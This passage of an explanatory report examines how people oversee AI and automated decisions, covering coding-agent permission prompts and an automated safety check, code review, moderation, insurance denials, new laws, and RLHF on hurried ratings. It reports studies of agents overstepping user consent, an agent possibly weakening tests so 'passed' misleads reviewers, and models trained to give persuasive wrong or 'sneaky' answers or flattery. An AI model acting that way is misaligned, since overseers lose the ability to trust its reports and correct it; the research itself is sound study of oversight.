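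A person who goes to the student may do better than software that waits for the student to ask for help. Langreo's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (2026) reports that a human tutor's involvement is a key factor in whether AI-assisted tutoring works. The strongest results so far come from AI that advises the human tutor, according to *Research on AI Tutoring*, a summary from NSSA, a Stanford programme that promotes tutoring.

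Students can be led to do more work without doing it better. In a study by Lim and colleagues, some teachers received AI summaries of how their classes were doing, including which students needed support. Their students were more likely to start and finish assignments, but their classes' average scores did not rise. Similarly, if a manager receives reports on which reviewers skip explanations, the reviewers might open more explanations without catching more faults.

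### How far overseers resemble students

A traditional tutoring program's hints are normally right, and students read them to learn. A student who copies the last hint gets the correct answer and loses only the practice. An overseer who copies a wrong verdict has immediately failed at her job, while copying a right one does her employer no harm that day. The link between gaming and test scores therefore can't be used to estimate how many faults an inattentive overseer will miss. It is more relevant to whether she will still be able to judge the work after a year of approving it.

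A student also knows she has a problem when the program marks her answer wrong. A developer overseeing an AI gets no such prompt to ask for an explanation, because a dangerous command looks like the harmless ones around it. If the median student asks for help in only 17% of sessions with a known mistake, a "show explanation" button on an approval screen will probably get even less use when it matters. Overseers are paid adults and may be more diligent than schoolchildren, although most of Anthropic's professional testers approved the dangerous command.

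Those testers' behavior also weakens Baker and colleagues' case for aiming remedies only at the people who game. Targeting makes sense in a classroom where observers saw one student in four gaming, because a general delay would punish the other three. But when 86% of reviewers let a dangerous command through, there is no diligent majority to protect, so a change that affects everyone is easier to justify.

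Students' habit of reading only what they need to finish carries over fairly well to overseers, which is another reason to put the most important fact where overseers can hardly miss it. Tutoring programs have an advantage because students, unlike overseers, can't finish without entering an answer.

Teachers who use AI to prepare lessons are the people in this research most like real overseers, because they decide whether the AI's work is good enough for a class. Sungu and colleagues gave secondary teachers in Turkey an AI tool for a wide range of teaching tasks. The teachers used it mainly to generate materials, which they accepted with minimal revision. Their students became less motivated, and test scores fell among students of the weaker teachers, though not overall. Walker and colleagues note that the study doesn't show that uncritical acceptance caused either effect. The study does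 suggest that professional knowledge and responsibility for a class aren't enough to make people edit AI output.

The remedies with the best results in tutoring software, extra exercises and the rule of three correct answers in a row, both require a program that can check responses against the right answer. An approval screen has no right answers to check against, so an employer could use these remedies only with seeded checks. A reviewer who missed a planted fault might have to catch three in a row before returning to the ordinary queue. Someone who catches 60% of faults would need about nine planted faults, on average. Someone who catches 14%, roughly the rate among Anthropic's testers, would need more than 400, so she would have to start reading or be stuck there for days. The employer would also have to count wrong refusals, or she could pass by refusing everything, much as students tick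 every box until they can move on.

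## Records from coding agents, code review, content moderation and claims handling

Unlike a tutoring program's log, a workplace approval log usually records only the click and the time, not whether the decision was right. But it covers far more decisions than any experiment, and they are real decisions made by people with something at stake.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approve 97% of single permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, which set out the agent's intended actions before it starts work. The company concludes that many people approve commands by reflex and examine plans more closely.

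### Why people reject plans but not commands

Careful readers could also produce this gap. If 39% of plans weren't what the user wanted and 3% of commands were objectionable, someone who studied every request would reject those same shares. Rejecting a plan is also less disruptive than refusing a command, because the agent hasn't done any work yet and "no" is a normal way to ask for a different approach. Refusing a command holds up a job the developer asked for.

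Plans are also easier to judge than commands. A developer can compare "replace the billing table" with what she had in mind, but she can't do that with "python3 setup.py". On the cost-benefit account, she reads the plan because it is worth her time. Plans probably come up less often, so she has less chance to form a habit of accepting them. Some people may ask for a plan only when they intend to check it, in which case people who review plans would be a more careful group than people who approve commands.

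The 39% is evidence against one explanation of the 97%, that users won't read anything an agent writes. But it doesn't measure how often users catch faults, because someone may reject a plan for its choice of tools and overlook the step that deletes her data. Anthropic could distinguish between these explanations by planting the same fault, such as deleting a database, as a step in some users' plans and as a single command for others.

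Many commands never reach a person. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Anthropic says 5% allow any command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Under a rule like that, the setup script from the opening example would run without a prompt. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

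These settings make the 97% harder to interpret. The least patient users drop out of the count when they switch the prompts off, which should lower the approval rate. Rules also remove prompts for routine commands, so the remaining prompts should be more doubtful than average, and an attentive reader would refuse more of them. Anthropic reported a 93% approval rate in an earlier post, so refusals may have fallen by more than half, from 7% to 3%. The agent may have improved, users may have become less careful, or the company may have counted differently.

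The settings also don't record why a developer turned off the prompts. She may be tired of them, or her agent may run on an isolated machine where it can't do much damage.

### An automated check in place of most prompts

Anthropic has responded to approval fatigue by asking people for approval less often. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on its individual and team plans start in auto mode unless the user has chosen another mode. In auto mode, the agent can read and search files freely. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because the developer can undo those edits. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a separate language model that decides whether to block them.

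This check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the second reasons about it more carefully and clears most of the false alarms. If the second stage also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the developer starts getting permission prompts again. Auto mode also suspends broad permission rules for languages such as Python, since they would let commands bypass the check.

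The check sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's messages, including its explanations, and the results of its tools. The company worried that the agent could persuade the check to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. When the company restored the removed material, the check performed worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users wanted. An AI's written reasons similarly swayed the screeners in Lane and colleagues' study. It would be worth testing whether human approvers also do better when they see only the request and the command.

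The two stages together blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a set of 10,000 actions from Anthropic's staff, while the quick stage alone would have blocked 8.5%. The check let through 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, a request to "clean up" a set of changes isn't permission to overwrite the project's history.

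Those 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes oversteps that nobody noticed, which may well be the hardest to recognise. The rate in ordinary use could be higher than 17% as a result.

Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every action, and still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The 13.6% catch rate among its paid testers suggests that few people read that carefully. At Gusto, one of the companies using auto mode, only about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included a block. A developer whose prompts return after weeks without any is in a similar position to Mackworth's watchers, except that three blocks in a row give her a fairly clear warning.

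### Comparing flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm agents did in real use when users approved actions manually and when they used auto mode. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data with the company. A language model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for it. A severity of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harm that was at least this severe and that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

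Users chose their own mode, so this is not a randomised comparison. Anyone who followed Anthropic's advice to review changes to live systems herself would have put the most dangerous work in the manual group. Some manual sessions may also have involved little manual approval, since a developer with a broad rule allowing Python never saw most of her agent's Python commands. If the gap comes largely from auto mode suspending such rules, that still counts in auto mode's favour, but we learn little from it about how well people review the commands they do see.

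Comparing only flagged sessions is also a problem because two equally dangerous modes could produce Anthropic's percentages, as in the invented example below.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm, all of them flagged | 60 | 60 |
| Flagged sessions in total | 952 | 2,500 |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |

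The difference arises only because the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode. That could happen if auto-mode sessions run longer and so contain more activity that can trigger a flag. But longer sessions also give an agent more chances to do harm, which would make auto mode look worse than it is. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it examined or what share of each mode's sessions its systems flagged, so the real difference could be larger or smaller than the reported one. Anthropic could measure it by randomly assigning new users to one mode or the other and counting the harm in all their sessions.

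### Reviewing code that an agent wrote

Among Anthropic's business customers, people who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, though they chose to use it and may already have been more productive. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that somebody normally reviews before it becomes part of a project. When fewer people check each command, more depends on this later review.

Reviewers seem less willing to accept AI-written changes than users are to approve commands. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers produced with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers accepted 83.8% of them, compared with 91% of a set written by people. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) covers more than 456,000 pull requests from five coding agents, which maintainers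 also accepted less often than human work.

A lower acceptance rate could reflect careful reviewers or worse code. Of the Claude Code changes that maintainers accepted, 54.9% went in without revision, but the record also doesn't show which of these needed no revision and which nobody read.

Reviewers' time is becoming scarcer. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reported in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025) that teams with heavy AI use merged 98% more pull requests. Their average pull request was 154% larger, and review time rose by 91%. If reviewers had spent all of that time reading, they would have spent about a quarter less time on each line (1.91/2.54 = 0.75). Review time in such data generally includes waiting, so attention per line could have fallen much further.

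Larger changes appear to get worse reviews. Jason Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006) describes 2,500 reviews at Cisco, in which reviewers reported fewer defects per line in changes longer than a few hundred lines. Cohen's company sold review software, and long changes may contain fewer defects per line anyway, because they often include code moved from elsewhere. But *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (Bosu, Greiler and Bird, 2015) reports that at Microsoft, a smaller share of reviewers' comments were useful when a change touched more files.

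Google's engineers make much smaller changes, with a median of 24 lines, according to *Modern Code Review* by Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018). At 500 lines an hour, a reviewer can read 24 lines in about three minutes, while a 1,000-line change from an agent would take two hours. An employer could require agents to submit small changes, but someone would still have to judge how they fit together.

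Software projects also keep records of bugs, so researchers can check whether poorly reviewed code had more of them. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) did this for three open-source projects in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality*. They estimated that parts of a project had up to two extra defects after release if many changes had skipped review, and up to five if changes had been reviewed with little participation, such as an approval without any discussion. This is some evidence that a hasty approval gives little protection, although the same parts may have been harder to write and review. The study also counted only bugs that somebody found and reported.

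A log also can't show whether the reviewer was looking in the right place. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a reviewer examining a compact summary of changes that have passed their tests, where the record may not show whether she saw the riskiest decisions. If an agent had weakened one of those tests, the word "passed" would falsely reassure her. Jarmak also distinguishes advisory reviews, where a rejection is recorded but the change can still run, from gates that stop it.

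### Seconds per post and reversals on appeal

Content moderators have less time than code reviewers, and they often start from a post that software has already flagged. Paul Barrett of New York University reported in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (2020) that Facebook's roughly 15,000 moderators reviewed about three million items a day. Even if every moderator worked every day, each would have to review 200 items, which leaves less than two and a half minutes per item in an eight-hour shift. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2018 that reviewers made the wrong call in more than one case in ten. Barrett pointed out that this implied about 300,000 mistakes a day.

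Quality targets don't necessarily reward the right decision. *The Trauma Floor* (Casey Newton, 2019) describes a contractor's office in Phoenix where moderators had an accuracy target of 95%. Auditors measured accuracy by how often they agreed with a sample of each person's decisions, so a moderator could protect her score by predicting what the auditor would think.

Platforms publish much more about removals than about how often moderators reject what the software flags. Some indirect evidence comes from YouTube in 2020, when the pandemic kept many of its moderators at home and it let software remove more videos without human review. *Responsible Policy Enforcement During Covid-19* reports that the share of appealed removals that YouTube reversed rose from 25% in the first quarter of that year to 50% in the second.

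Moderators had presumably been stopping many of the software's mistakes, but we can't tell from the change how many. YouTube had also chosen to accept more wrongful removals in sensitive areas such as child safety, so some of the extra mistakes came from this stricter policy. People appealed fewer than 3% of removals, probably in cases they thought they could win.

Appeals mostly expose wrongful removals, because someone whose video is taken down has a reason to complain. If software flags a harmful post and a moderator wrongly clears it, the people it harms may never learn that anyone reviewed it. A platform that judged moderators by how often their decisions were reversed on appeal would therefore encourage them to leave doubtful posts up.

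The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report how many decisions they reverse after complaints and indicators of their automated tools' accuracy. Those figures would be more useful for judging human review if platforms also had to publish how often moderators overrule a flag and how often an independent check finds they were right.

### Insurance denials

The best-known record of reviews too short to be genuine comes from the health insurer Cigna. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) obtained internal company records for their ProPublica and Capitol Forum investigation, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment under a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. PxDx compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests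 and treatments that Cigna would pay for, and passed the claim to a doctor for denial if they didn't match. A former Cigna doctor said that signing off 50 denials at once took about ten seconds.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the log is enough to rule out individual review. It doesn't show that the denials were wrong, since a simple comparison of codes may often give the right answer. Cigna said that the investigation was biased and incomplete, and that PxDx was a simple sorting tool rather than AI. It also said that PxDx didn't deny anyone care because it applied after treatment, but patients could still be left with the bill.

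The doctors' motives are also unclear, because the 1.2-second average fits several explanations. They may not have cared, Cigna may have given them too many claims to read, or they may have believed that the matching had already settled the question.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. He accepted that relying on an algorithm could breach health plans that promised a decision by a medical director. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling did not settle what the doctors had read.

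Blogs often confuse this with a case against UnitedHealth that did not involve PxDx or the 1.2 seconds. In November 2023, families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long older patients will need care after leaving hospital. They alleged that the company used the program's estimates to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. In February 2025, the judge let their contract claims proceed and dismissed several others.

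The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege that more than 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. These figures don't establish the 90% error rate that some accounts attribute to the software, because they don't show how many of the other denials were wrong. If UnitedHealth denied 10,000 claims, patients appealed 20 of the denials, and 18 appeals succeeded, then at least 18 denials were wrong, or 0.18%. The other 9,980 could all have been right or all wrong, so the true error rate could be anything from 0.18% to 99.98%.

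### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

Public agencies sometimes have a better way to judge overrides. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether to investigate reports that a child is at risk. Since 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 for each report, based on public records about the family. Workers disagreed with the scores about a third of the time, according to research that the Associated Press described in *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* (2022).

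On its own, that rate shows that the workers weren't rubber-stamping, but their disagreements could still have been mistaken. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) were able to learn more because a technical fault had caused the tool to miscalculate some scores. They worked out what the tool should have shown, and report in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

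The fault acted as a large, unplanned set of seeded checks, and the workers did better than many of the people in the experiments. This may be because they had heard the caller's account, which the tool didn't use, and could look up the family's records. A developer who sees only a command and the agent's reason for it has much less information.

An "error" here means a score that differed from what the tool should have calculated, and even the correct score could be a poor guide to a child's safety. Workers also followed some of the faulty scores. But this result is stronger evidence than the one-third override rate, because it shows that workers overruled the tool more often when it had malfunctioned.

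### How the law tests whether a review was real

Legislators have begun to require human review of automated decisions, so regulators need a way to recognise sham reviews. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concentrates on system design, requiring providers to build high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also explicitly names automation bias and requires that the design enable overseers to remain aware of it.

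Making reviewers aware of automation bias is a weak safeguard if, as Parasuraman and Manzey found, instructions don't prevent it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate confirmation should help, because a second person who knows that the first has agreed has less reason to check. The article sets no minimum review time or error-detection rate, so an inspector could still find a reviewer ignoring a well-designed screen.

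Colorado's new rules focus more on what the reviewer did. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the text that the state's attorney general adopted on 19 November 2026. If an employer looks at a system's score, rank or recommendation for a person before or during a decision, the rules presume that the output influenced the outcome. The employer must then notify people it rejects and offer them a human review, unless it can produce evidence against the presumption.

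In one of the rules' examples, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption still applies, but records of the manager's own review could probably rebut it. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else could not rebut it that way.

The kinds of evidence that Colorado accepts fit the four ways for a review to fail.

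| Cause of failure | Evidence that counts against the presumption | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill | The reviewer had expertise in the subject | Experts also overrely on AI |
| Lack of time | She had the time reasonably necessary | She may not have used it |
| Lack of authority | She had the power to make her own assessment | Her manager may discourage dissent informally |
| Lack of effort | She analysed substantial information other than the AI's output | Her notes may be boilerplate |

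The rules also count decisions that went against the AI's output as evidence of independence. This gives employers a reason to collect disagreements, whether or not the disagreements are correct. A recruiter who overruled one recommendation in ten at random would build a convincing record while catching only a tenth of the AI's mistakes, whereas one who checked everything and found no mistakes would have no disagreements to show.

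The law is more demanding about the review that a rejected person can request. According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology*, a trained reviewer must work without AI assistance, consider relevant primary evidence, have the authority to change the decision and not default to the system's output. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would also have protected the reviewer from retaliation and from pressure by senior managers.

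That draft would have required employers to keep the times of each review, a written justification and a list of the evidence available to the reviewer. Such a list doesn't show which evidence the reviewer opened, and written justifications can be empty too. In *Textual Evidence for the Perfunctoriness of Independent Medical Reviews*, Brasoveanu, Moodie and Agrawal (2020) argued from the wording of review decisions that outside reviews of insurers' denials were themselves perfunctory. To prevent empty justifications, the draft would have required reasons specific to the evidence rather than a restatement of the system's general logic.

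The draft also accepted some fairly limited reviews. In one example, a shop's software refuses a customer a credit card, and the reviewer only has to confirm that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the minimum. This is reasonable when a fixed rule decides the outcome, but it would be a poor test of a system that weighs many facts, because such a system can work exactly as designed and still be wrong about somebody.

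The Colorado General Assembly left another gap in the law by exempting tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. A summary can steer a reviewer as effectively as a score can, especially if it omits a fact that would have changed her mind. An employer could replace its scores with flattering or unflattering summaries and argue that the law no longer applied.

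California's rules, which take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's law, create a different incentive. They cover a system only if it makes a significant decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A company that can show all this falls outside the rules for automated decisions, so it has a strong reason to describe a quick glance as analysis.

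Nobody knows yet how strictly Colorado will apply its tests. When Staney wrote in early December, the rules were adopted but not yet final, and a court order had paused enforcement. The order came from the AI company xAI's challenge to an earlier version of the law, and the National Law Review notes that the new version removed many of the disputed provisions. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation.

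Staney, who has worked in recruitment for 20 years, can't remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how she reached a decision, although employers did track how fast she worked. Recording which documents she opened and what reasons she gave would be an improvement, but seeded checks would be better. An employer could add a few invented applicants with strong work samples and deliberately low AI scores, then count how many the recruiter advanced despite the scores. If she advanced most of them, she must have looked at more than the score, whatever her motive.

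## Training AI systems on the judgments of hurried reviewers

A recruiter who follows an AI's score without looking at anything else harms the applicants she is reviewing, but a careless rating used to train a model can harm everyone who uses that model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs or choose the better of two. Because it is impractical to ask people about every output, developers train a reward model to predict the ratings, then adjust the original model so that its outputs score well with the reward model. If raters approve what looks right at a glance, the reward model learns to score such outputs highly, and training favours answers and explanations of that kind.

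Suppose a model could answer a question in two ways, and raters approved the answers at these invented rates:

| | Approvals after a glance | Approvals after careful reading |
|---|---|---|
| Plain right answer | 70% | 95% |
| Persuasive wrong answer | 80% | 20% |

The wrong answer wins only when more than about 88% of the ratings are hurried. If half the raters read carefully, the right answer wins by 82.5% to 50%.

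Raters who glance at answers do more damage than raters who click at random, because hurried raters can all make the same mistake. If random raters approve each answer half the time, the right answer still gets more approvals on average as long as someone reads carefully, though the developer needs more ratings to detect the difference.

The model might also give a persuasive right answer, which wins 80% of hurried ratings and 95% of careful ones. If 90% of ratings are hurried, this answer beats the persuasive wrong one by only 7.5 percentage points. The hazard is therefore greatest on questions where a persuasive wrong answer is much easier for the model to produce than a right one.

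### What happened to models trained on ratings

Raters reward some things other than accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people in Anthropic's preference data were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering. Neither case shows that hurry was the cause, since a rater with plenty of time may also enjoy being agreed with.

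*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. Afterwards, more than 80% of its answers got the top rating, a 48% increase, but misleading language became more common. In a test of political neutrality, weasel words rose by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether this kind of training makes errors harder to catch. They trained one small model to answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

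| | Questions, trained on untimed human verdicts | Questions, trained on public votes | Programs, trained on two easy tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approvals after training | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |
| Mistaken verdicts overall, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

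The models barely improved at either task. People kept up their effort, using their full three minutes on the questions before and after the models were trained and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

Only this final test had a time limit, so the experiment doesn't show what training on hurried ratings does. The programming version comes closest to showing this. Because people in a pilot wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests available. The trained model's faulty programs often passed every test that people wrote for them. These programs were also more tangled, which forced people to depend on tests instead of reading the code.

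Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since seriously criticized the results on questions. They report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward models never received the passages. The model answering the questions received only the opening of each passage, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough to determine the answer. When they reran the original training, the model gave the same letter about 98% of the time. After they switched to a newer model, supplied the full passages and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They retested only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the human judgments.

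*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. This is a fair imitation of a very unmotivated rater, who never opens the source, but it doesn't justify withholding most of the passage from the model that has to answer. A model that can't find the right answer can gain little except by sounding right, as in the invented example.

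Chandna and colleagues restored the passage to both models at once. Nobody in this exchange tested the case that matters most for low engagement, in which a model has everything it needs to answer correctly but its raters don't check the source. The programming result has held up better. The training setup cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

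### Who gives the ratings

Much public feedback comes from untrained, anonymous people who spend as little as a minute on it, according to Wen and colleagues. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write that people often stop looking once they find an acceptable option, and that adding an irrelevant option can change which of two others they prefer. They argue that such habits contaminate the ratings used to train AI systems, but note that researchers have rarely applied this psychology to judgments of open-ended text.

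Paid raters may also hand the job to an AI. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site used a language model for a summarising task. The sample was small. Choosing between two answers also takes less effort than writing a summary, so fewer raters may use an AI for it. If many do, their ratings will agree without anybody having read the answers.

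### A feedback loop that remains a hypothesis

Mitchell and colleagues, who want employers to redesign oversight jobs, also describe how training on poor oversight could make that oversight worse. A tired overseer approves an agent's plan because it reads fluently. If the developer counts that approval as a success and trains on it, the agent may start producing more confident summaries and simpler plans that are easy to skim. The next overseer then has even less reason to read closely. This can happen without the developer intending it, whenever approval doesn't reliably mean that the work was checked well.

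Researchers have measured parts of this loop. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, raters prefer agreeable answers, and Wen and colleagues' programming model became harder to check. But none of this shows that tired people's approvals changed how an agent explains itself, or that the change made overseers miss more faults. A developer could test both steps by training one copy of a model on approvals reviewers gave in the morning and another on approvals the same people gave at the end of a shift. Fresh reviewers could then look for faults planted in each copy's work.

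### Training for answers that people can check

Developers can instead train a model to produce work that is easy to verify. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at OpenAI did this with school mathematics problems. They first rewarded a model only for reaching the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable, and people who had 45 seconds to check each one became slower and less accurate.

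The researchers then set up a contest between a solver and a much smaller model that checked its work. In each round, they trained the checker to tell right solutions from wrong ones, then trained the solver in two roles. The solver earned the most for convincing the checker with correct solutions in the helpful role and with wrong solutions in the sneaky role. The next round's checker trained on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, and so became harder to fool.

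Over successive rounds, people with 45 seconds became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones, though the second result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The helpful solver was about as easy to check as the model had been before this training and much more accurate, but it was less accurate than the version rewarded only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax, and suggest that a model might avoid it by solving the problem separately from writing the proof it shows people.

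The method requires problems with known answers, which most oversight work lacks. Its results also depend on the checker's size. A checker with a ten-thousandth of the solver's computing power made training unstable, and one as large as the solver left the solutions hard for people to read.

Other researchers apply a similar idea to checking a model's answers while it is in use. In *Self-Proving Models*, by Amit and colleagues, a model learns to prove to a fixed checking program that each of its answers is correct. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) puts a fallible person in the checker's place. In one example, an organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. She randomly picks which requirements to check, so the AI can't steer her away from a fault. But if the schedule breaks one of 50 requirements, ten random checks find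 the fault only 20% of the time.

Some tasks allow much stronger random checks. Freivalds' test, which checks the product of two large tables of numbers, catches any wrong result at least half the time, so five tests miss one at most about 3% of the time. More checks also give a tired person more chances to make a mistake. If she wrongly fails 2% of sound items, she will reject a faultless schedule 18% of the time after ten checks. Zhang and colleagues prove limits on both kinds of error, given assumptions about how reliable the person is, but their simulations used only AI models.

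### Adding a critic

A second AI can also do some of the checking for the rater. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested this with programming problems and logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, the strong model defended its answer and there was no critic.

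The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point score that weights right and wrong answers equally. Most of the gain came from judges approving fewer wrong answers, which matters because those approvals reinforce bad behavior in a model trained on them. The critic's first statement produced nearly all of the gain, so later rounds of argument would waste a judge's time.

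In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and adding it made no difference. Having a critic also seemed to discourage the judges from checking. In the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, one judge worked through the problem itself 67–82% of the time without a critic, but only 16–31% of the time with one. It summarised the criticism instead. Elasky and colleagues used no human judges and trained no model on the verdicts, and five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

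In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tried a similar aid on people. Each of 192 participants asked a chatbot about four hard two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. They knew the chatbot was usually right, and its initial answers were right for exactly three of each person's four questions. Half the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers.

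People got 55% of the questions right on their own and 71% after talking with the chatbot, but they would have got 75% by accepting its initial answers. They reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the chatbot's initial answer was wrong, and in 20 of those the chatbot had changed its answer during the conversation. When its initial answer was right, they were still wrong about 18% of the time. Arguments for both sides made people more accurate in the cases where the chatbot was wrong, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison, and the arguments had no clear benefit overall.

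These people took their time, spending about seven minutes on each question, and Recchia and colleagues replaced anyone who averaged less than two. Telling some of them about a £6 bonus had no clear effect, but they could earn it only if an AI that imitated their questioning became much more accurate, and nobody earned it. In a second study, people became more confident in an AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Extra effort can therefore strengthen a mistaken belief if people mainly look for supporting evidence.

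### Screening, with random review of the rest

An employer can also save reviewers' attention by having a second model screen everything. People then review what it flags and a random sample of what it passes. The sample addresses the main weakness of the automatic filter described earlier, which left the developer with 517 of 10,000 requests to review but let through two dangerous ones that nobody saw.

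A random sample reveals little about faults that rare. If the developer also reviewed 500 of the 9,483 requests that the filter had cleared, she would nearly double her work and have only about a one in ten chance of finding either of the two dangerous ones. If she found no faults, she could conclude with 95% confidence only that the filter had missed fewer than about 57, assuming she would have recognised any fault she saw.

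Random review is much more useful for training data, where mistakes are common. A developer could pay careful people to redo 300 randomly chosen ratings without a time limit. If they disagreed with 20% of the originals, the standard error would be about 2.3 percentage points, small enough to tell a bad batch of ratings from an average one. Mitchell and colleagues also want developers to audit approvals against independent measures of oversight before training on them.

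A screening model that learns from rewards can stop checking when errors become rare, just as a person can. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an auditor that checks another model's work. The auditor receives a reward for each error it catches, a penalty for every check and a further penalty for each false alarm. If these are 10, 1 and 2, checking is worthwhile only while the other model is right less than 75% of the time. At 75%, the expected reward of 2.5 equals the expected penalty (1 + 0.75 × 2). Agarwal and colleagues therefore keep adjusting both models' rewards during training. This reduced a small model's hallucinations on programming tests by up to 52%, but the study had no human reviewers.

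### Whether AI judges can stand in for unmotivated people

Voudouris and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute name five bottlenecks in human supervision. The table gives an invented example of each and a rough judgment of whether an AI judge would relieve it.

| Bottleneck | Example | Would an AI judge help? |
|---|---|---|
| Biased and context-sensitive judgement | A rater prefers an answer because it is longer | Only partly, because AI judges have biases too |
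| Plural and contested values | Raters disagree about whether a blunt answer is rude | No, because someone must still decide whose view counts |
| Limited attention and throughput | A rater skims her two-hundredth answer | Yes, if the judge really checks each answer |
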